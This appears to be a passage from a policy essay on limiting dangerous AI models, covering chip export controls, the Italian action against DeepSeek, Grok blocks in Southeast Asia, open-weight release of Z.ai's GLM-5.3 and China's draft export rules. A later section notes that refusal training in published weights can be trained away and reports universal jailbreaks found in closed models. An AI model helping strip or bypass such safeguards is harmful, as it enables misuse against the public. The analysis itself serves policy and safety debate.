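Enforcement has been slow even where the law was clearer. In 2024, American authorities began investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive drew public attention to the company. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

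McGuire argued that blacklisting Megaspeed would barely affect the company because the listing left out a provision covering chips made abroad with American technology. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says a separate worldwide rule already covers the most advanced chips, so the gap matters mainly for weaker ones. Either way, Washington took about two years to blacklist one company, which is several times longer than the lead the controls are supposed to protect.

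Congress may soon tighten the controls. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which would reduce the legal doubt about the November rule. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, at first through negotiations with allies.

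The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way for officials to detect diversion. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on November 30 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud customers to use its tracking software. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March gave the government a year to impose the requirement and allowed periodic audits instead of surprise ones. A smuggler who knew when the auditors were coming could borrow the missing chips for the day. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

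### Whether controls make China self-sufficient

Critics say the controls protect the lead now but will destroy it later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). By the time Trump allowed H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. Huawei now says it outsells Nvidia in China. Huang has an obvious interest in selling more there, but a guaranteed market does help Huawei pay for better chips.

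The November rule has added to that demand. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 and may move up to half of that spending to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report summarized in Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). DeepSeek has published the software it uses to run one of its models on Huawei chips, which makes it easier for other companies to switch.

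Demand alone doesn't ensure supply, though. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reported that Huawei admits it can't make enough chips even for China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, increased its total monthly capacity by only about 10% in the year to September, according to figures in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. The same article cites a CNBC report that the American lead could widen through 2027. Tencent expects to spend less overall next year, which suggests that Chinese chips can't simply replace the American ones.

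After a classified briefing in April, the leaders of two House committees reached the opposite conclusion to Huang's. They said in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026) that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had strengthened America's advantage. Both views can be right over different periods. Controls hurt China most while its factories can't meet demand, but they also give it a reason to build more factories. Equipment controls are the best way to address this, because they limit how quickly China can build them.

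Repeated reversals may be the worst policy. In 2025 Washington banned sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to China, and later allowed sales of the more powerful H200. The ban convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on American suppliers, and the reversal gave up part of the advantage the ban was supposed to secure. Steadier controls might slow China for a few years, but the delay would improve safety only if Congress used that time to pass the safety rules.

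## What can still be enforced once a model has crossed a border

Chip controls can slow a foreign developer's next model, but they don't affect a model that people already use. A government's options for that model depend on how people access it. A developer has as much control over its own app or website as it has over a closed model, even if it has also published the weights, but it has no such control over downloaded copies.

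| Measure | Closed service | Developer's app for a published model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the developer | Can change or end the service everywhere | Can change or end the app, but not other companies' versions | Can stop the next release, but not existing copies |
| Blocking an app or site | Cuts off most local users | Cuts off most local users of that app | No effect |
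| Removal from hosting platforms | Nothing to remove | No effect on the app | Makes new copies harder to get |
| Duties on cloud providers | Useful if the developer rents local servers | Useful if the developer rents local servers | Cover people who rent computers, but not those who own them |
| Liability of users | The developer's records can identify offenders | The developer's records can identify offenders | Police have to find offenders without those records |

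An order to the developer is most effective against a closed service, as the American order on Fable 5 showed in June. If the Chinese government had sent Z.ai a similar order about GLM-5.2 the day after the model's release, Z.ai could have shut down its own service, but at least nine other companies were already offering the model.

Most governments can't force a foreign developer to obey their orders, but they can block its app or website. Two recent cases show that the effect of a block depends heavily on whether the developer wants to return to the country.

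### Italy and DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, as a free chatbot and as downloadable weights. On January 28, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the chatbot how they handled personal data. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU data protection law did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores.

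On January 30, ten days after R1's release, the Garante ordered the companies behind it to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante, 2025) found that the companies stored data in China without the required safeguards, had no representative in the EU and published their privacy policy only in English. It also recorded that the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but that the website still worked and registered users could log in.

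Italy's data protection authority issued its order against DeepSeek two days after its first question because it already had the power to do so and had used it before. datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* mentions the authority's preliminary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and notes that DeepSeek's model and code are freely available. The order covered only data DeepSeek's own service processed, so anyone in Italy could still download R1 or use it through another company.

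Leaving the weights available hardly weakened the order's privacy protection, because someone who runs R1 on a computer in Milan sends nothing to China. That solves most of the problem the Garante had found. If the concern had been that R1 could help people build weapons, the same order would have been almost useless, because anyone with a serious plan could have used the weights instead.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

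In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did so the next day. They were the first countries to ban it, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). The Philippines also blocked it. Malaysia's regulator appointed lawyers to start legal proceedings as well.

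By January 15, X had announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them undressed (Abo Marq, *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X’s Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images*, 2026). Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by January 26, after X agreed to safety measures (ContentAsia, *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block*, 2026). Indonesia followed on February 1, after X described its measures in a letter to the government. An Indonesian official said the ministry would keep checking them (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026). xAI also promised the Philippines a local version with no pornographic content (The News, *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*).

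The blocks don't account for all of xAI's changes. China Daily (2026) reported that, days before Indonesia acted, xAI had already decided to restrict image generation for most X users, and governments elsewhere were also complaining. But the three governments got specific commitments before they restored access, and Indonesia maintained its threat to suspend access again.

The outcomes differed mainly because the companies had different aims and the governments made different demands. X had users in all three countries and wanted to keep them, whereas DeepSeek said it had never operated in Italy. xAI could meet the main demand by changing software on its own servers. DeepSeek would have had to accept that EU law applied to it and change how it protected data stored in China to satisfy the Garante.

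Grok produced the images on xAI's servers, so one change stopped that supply in every country, including those that had not blocked Grok. People can make similar images with generators that run on their own computers, which X's promises do not affect. Blocking works best as a way to bargain with a company that can fix the problem, and a company that has already published its model may be unable to, even if it is willing.

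### Platforms, cloud providers and users

Governments can try to remove the weights from the platforms that distribute them, but this is difficult once there are many copies. Z.ai's model card on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3* (2026), listed 410,074 downloads in one month, though some were probably repeat or automated. It also listed three retrained versions and 37 compressed ones, each a separate set of files that someone would have to find and remove.

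Removing a model from Hugging Face, an American company, would not remove it from other platforms. Z.ai also published GLM-5.2 on ModelScope, a Chinese site, according to SemiAnalysis (2026). Even an immediate removal order might come too late, because anyone with a one-gigabit internet connection can download GLM-5.3, which is about as large as GLM-5.2, in under three and a half hours. Compressed to half a byte for each of its 753 billion parameters, GLM-5.3 takes up less than 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive.

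Removal is still useful against people who aren't determined. A company that follows the law won't build a product on a banned file, and a bored teenager may give up if the first search fails. Removal does very little against a criminal gang, which needs only one copy.

A copy also needs expensive hardware. Just loading the compressed version of GLM-5.3 would fill the memory of five H100 chips, so most people will rent computers to run it. Cloud providers can then do some of what the developer of a closed model does, such as screening requests, keeping records and banning abusive customers. They can use existing filters such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from Mistral that, according to The Next Web, checks text and images against rules written in plain language.

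How well this works depends on what the provider sells. A company that offers GLM-5.3 as a ready-made service knows which model its customers are using and can see their requests. A company that rents out bare machines may know neither, and could find out only by inspecting its customers' private files. Governments can at least require such a company to know who its customers are. According to The Vanguard USA, the American chip rule of November 16 already requires data centers to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A similar check on people who rent enough chips to run the largest models would make anonymous misuse harder, but it would not cover anyone who owns the hardware or rents it in a country without such a rule.

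The remaining targets for enforcement are the model's users. A government can fine a hospital that uses an unapproved model or prosecute a resident who makes sexual images of a classmate, whichever model they used. Attackers abroad are much harder to punish. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported, citing the security company CrowdStrike, that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Breaking into computers was already a crime in most of the world. The police lack a suspect they can find and arrest, and a new offense of misusing AI wouldn't give them one.

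### Why a published model can't be made safe again

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a published model can only publish a better version and hope people switch. People who want the dangerous behavior will keep the old one. AISI therefore calls the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model persistent and irreversible.

Safeguards don't survive publication well either. Filters, monitoring and user bans are separate from the model and only work while somebody controls access to it. The main safeguard inside the model is refusal training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. But refusals are stored in the model's weights along with everything else it has learned, and anyone who has the weights can change them with more training. AISI says this is often easy. Safeguards hardly interfered with its hacking tests of recent open-weight models, so its testers had little need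 to remove them.

Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompting techniques that bypass a model's safeguards on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But once xAI or Google learns of a jailbreak, the company can fix it for every user at once.

A developer can also leave out the dangerous ability, for example by removing certain material from the training data. That should last longer than a refusal, because an attacker would have to teach the model something new. How much longer depends on how hard that is, and GLM-5.3 gives some reason for concern. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from later training. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, up from 39 for GLM-5.2.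 Z.ai has skills and computing power that few criminals have, but a foreign intelligence service could try something similar with the published weights of GLM-5.2. A safety test of a published model therefore measures only its current abilities, which others may be able to improve.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Few controls work after a model's weights are published, so the period before publication matters most. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights, which it said would be "publicly available soon in two weeks". Until then, customers could use the model through Z.ai's own services, and selected security partners could test it in controlled environments. The model card says GLM-5.3's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected".

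Z.ai presented the release as good for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Axios reported that the company also acknowledged it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were public. The weights came out later in August.

Both sides of the argument about open release could cite the GLM-5.3 case. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to stay registered for as long as they use the models best at hacking. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best available. OpenAI competes with Z.ai for customers, but Z.ai had just given much the same reason for its own restrictions.

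Two weeks is too short to fix much if the tests go badly. The delay was also voluntary, and Z.ai set the release date when it announced the testing. A real check before release would have to allow for keeping the weights private.

### China's draft export controls

China's government may be about to create such a check, though mostly for other reasons. On October 16, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may export only with a license or not at all. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 of them under AI. The ministries took comments until November 15 and required exporters to register covered exports from the first day. By early December the new list had not taken effect.

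The draft would require a license to export the weights and other core technology of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says a model needs to meet only one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on some measure, such as general performance, a specialized skill or the number of requests it handles.

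No Chinese model had passed the first test by October 20, and only four had passed the second, including Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 is well below 2 trillion parameters, so whether it needs a license would probably depend on the ranking, and the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, adds the condition that the developer trained the model on "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security or public safety if leaked. That would greatly narrow the license requirement. On November 20, the law firm Akin still considered the scope unsettled in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

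The Chinese controls exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. They also allow companies to let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. The American order in June, by contrast, treated online access as an export. The Chinese distinction makes some sense for preventing misuse, because a developer can cut off an online customer but not someone who has a copy of the model.

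But the draft treats publication, the one step nobody can reverse, less strictly than some private transfers. Open-source releases would get automatic licenses, so companies could publish once they registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A Chinese company installing a restricted model privately on an American cloud provider's servers would need an ordinary license. If it published the weights first, the technology would be public and apparently exempt. According to ChinaTalk, companies also have an incentive to publish new models before the rule becomes final.

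The main exception is for cyberattacks. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code, keeps changing it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. It would require licenses for some technology that finds software flaws. An automatic license presumably can't permit what the list prohibits, so Beijing could use the ban to stop a company from publishing a model that is very good at hacking. The ban's reach depends on whether officials apply it to general-purpose models that have this skill or only to tools designed for attacks.

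Companies have already changed what they release. On October 22, an account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). That was six days after the announcement, so registration didn't delay them for long. By mid-November, Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models before release, Ding and Anderson reported. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since it already sold some models only as a service. If Tencent and Moonshot weakened the skill instead of just teaching the models to refuse, the change may persist after people download them.

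### Which government can stop a release

The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so only the Chinese government can legally forbid their publication in advance. That makes China the most important developer jurisdiction for this danger, and a proposal that covers only California, Washington and Brussels leaves it out.

Market access gives other countries some influence over a developer, but how much depends on the developer's business. Z.ai sells its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's, so it has revenue to lose if it ignores American or European rules. A company that only posts free files has much less to lose. It could tell the European Commission what DeepSeek told the Garante, that it never entered the market. Even if the Commission won that argument in court, it might still have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no office, staff or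 bank account in Europe.

China's motives make its controls risky for others to rely on. ChinaTalk reads much of the draft as protection for intellectual property, and other parts as protection for the Chinese state. A model that threatened only foreign hospitals might not worry the officials who grant licenses. But their interests overlap with other countries' because an attacker can use published weights against Chinese power stations as easily as against German ones. The ministry cited attacks by "non-state actors" on critical infrastructure as a reason for the controls. American and European diplomats could therefore discuss specifics with Beijing, such as which test results should delay a release and whether it would share them.

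Even a strict Chinese rule wouldn't be enough by itself. If Chinese developers stopped publishing model weights, the danger would fall at first, but it would return as soon as a developer in any country published an equally capable model. An effective limit therefore has to cover every company near the frontier, but each company that joins makes it more profitable for the others to stay out and win the customers who want weights.

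### The case for leaving open release free

No government or company can switch off a copy of a model that a customer has already downloaded, which makes published weights hard to control and is also why many people depend on them. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes how Z.ai used the American ban on Fable 5 to promote its own model on this basis. The customer has to pay for the computers, maintenance and safety work, but many would accept that in return for a reliable supply. Indian businesses can keep using the Chinese models they have, but Shivam (2026) warns in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China's draft export controls leave them unsure whether they will get future ones.

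AISI warns about the risks but also lists benefits. Users can keep their data to themselves, adapt a model to a particular job and pay only for computing. Researchers can study how a model works internally, and some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights.

Letting officials decide what developers may publish also raises a political objection, because they could use the power for purposes that have little to do with safety. China's draft also covers systems that detect AI-generated content and, to ChinaTalk's surprise, technology for minority languages. A democratic government could misuse a licensing power too, for instance to protect a favored company from free competitors.

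These are good reasons to leave most models alone, but they are weaker for a model that makes a serious attack much easier, because the people harmed get no say in whether to accept the risk. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Defenders of open release can fairly reply that almost any useful capability is dangerous in some hands, and that a vague standard would let officials block whatever they liked.

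A narrower test would be how much a release adds to what people can already download. Once one model with a given ability is public, blocking the next one gains little and deprives its users of a choice, which is the logic of the Chinese exemption for public technology. A release matters more when the model is the first to go well beyond the others. GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many attack tasks as GLM-5.2, so its release changed what attackers could get, while a third model at the same level would change much less.

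This test would require review of only a few releases a year. A mistaken delay would make users wait some weeks or months, and officials could correct it, but they can't undo a mistaken release. The reviewers would need to publish their criteria and give reasons for any refusal, or the objection about official power would still apply. For Z.ai's next model, the reviewers would also need either Beijing's backing or Z.ai's consent.
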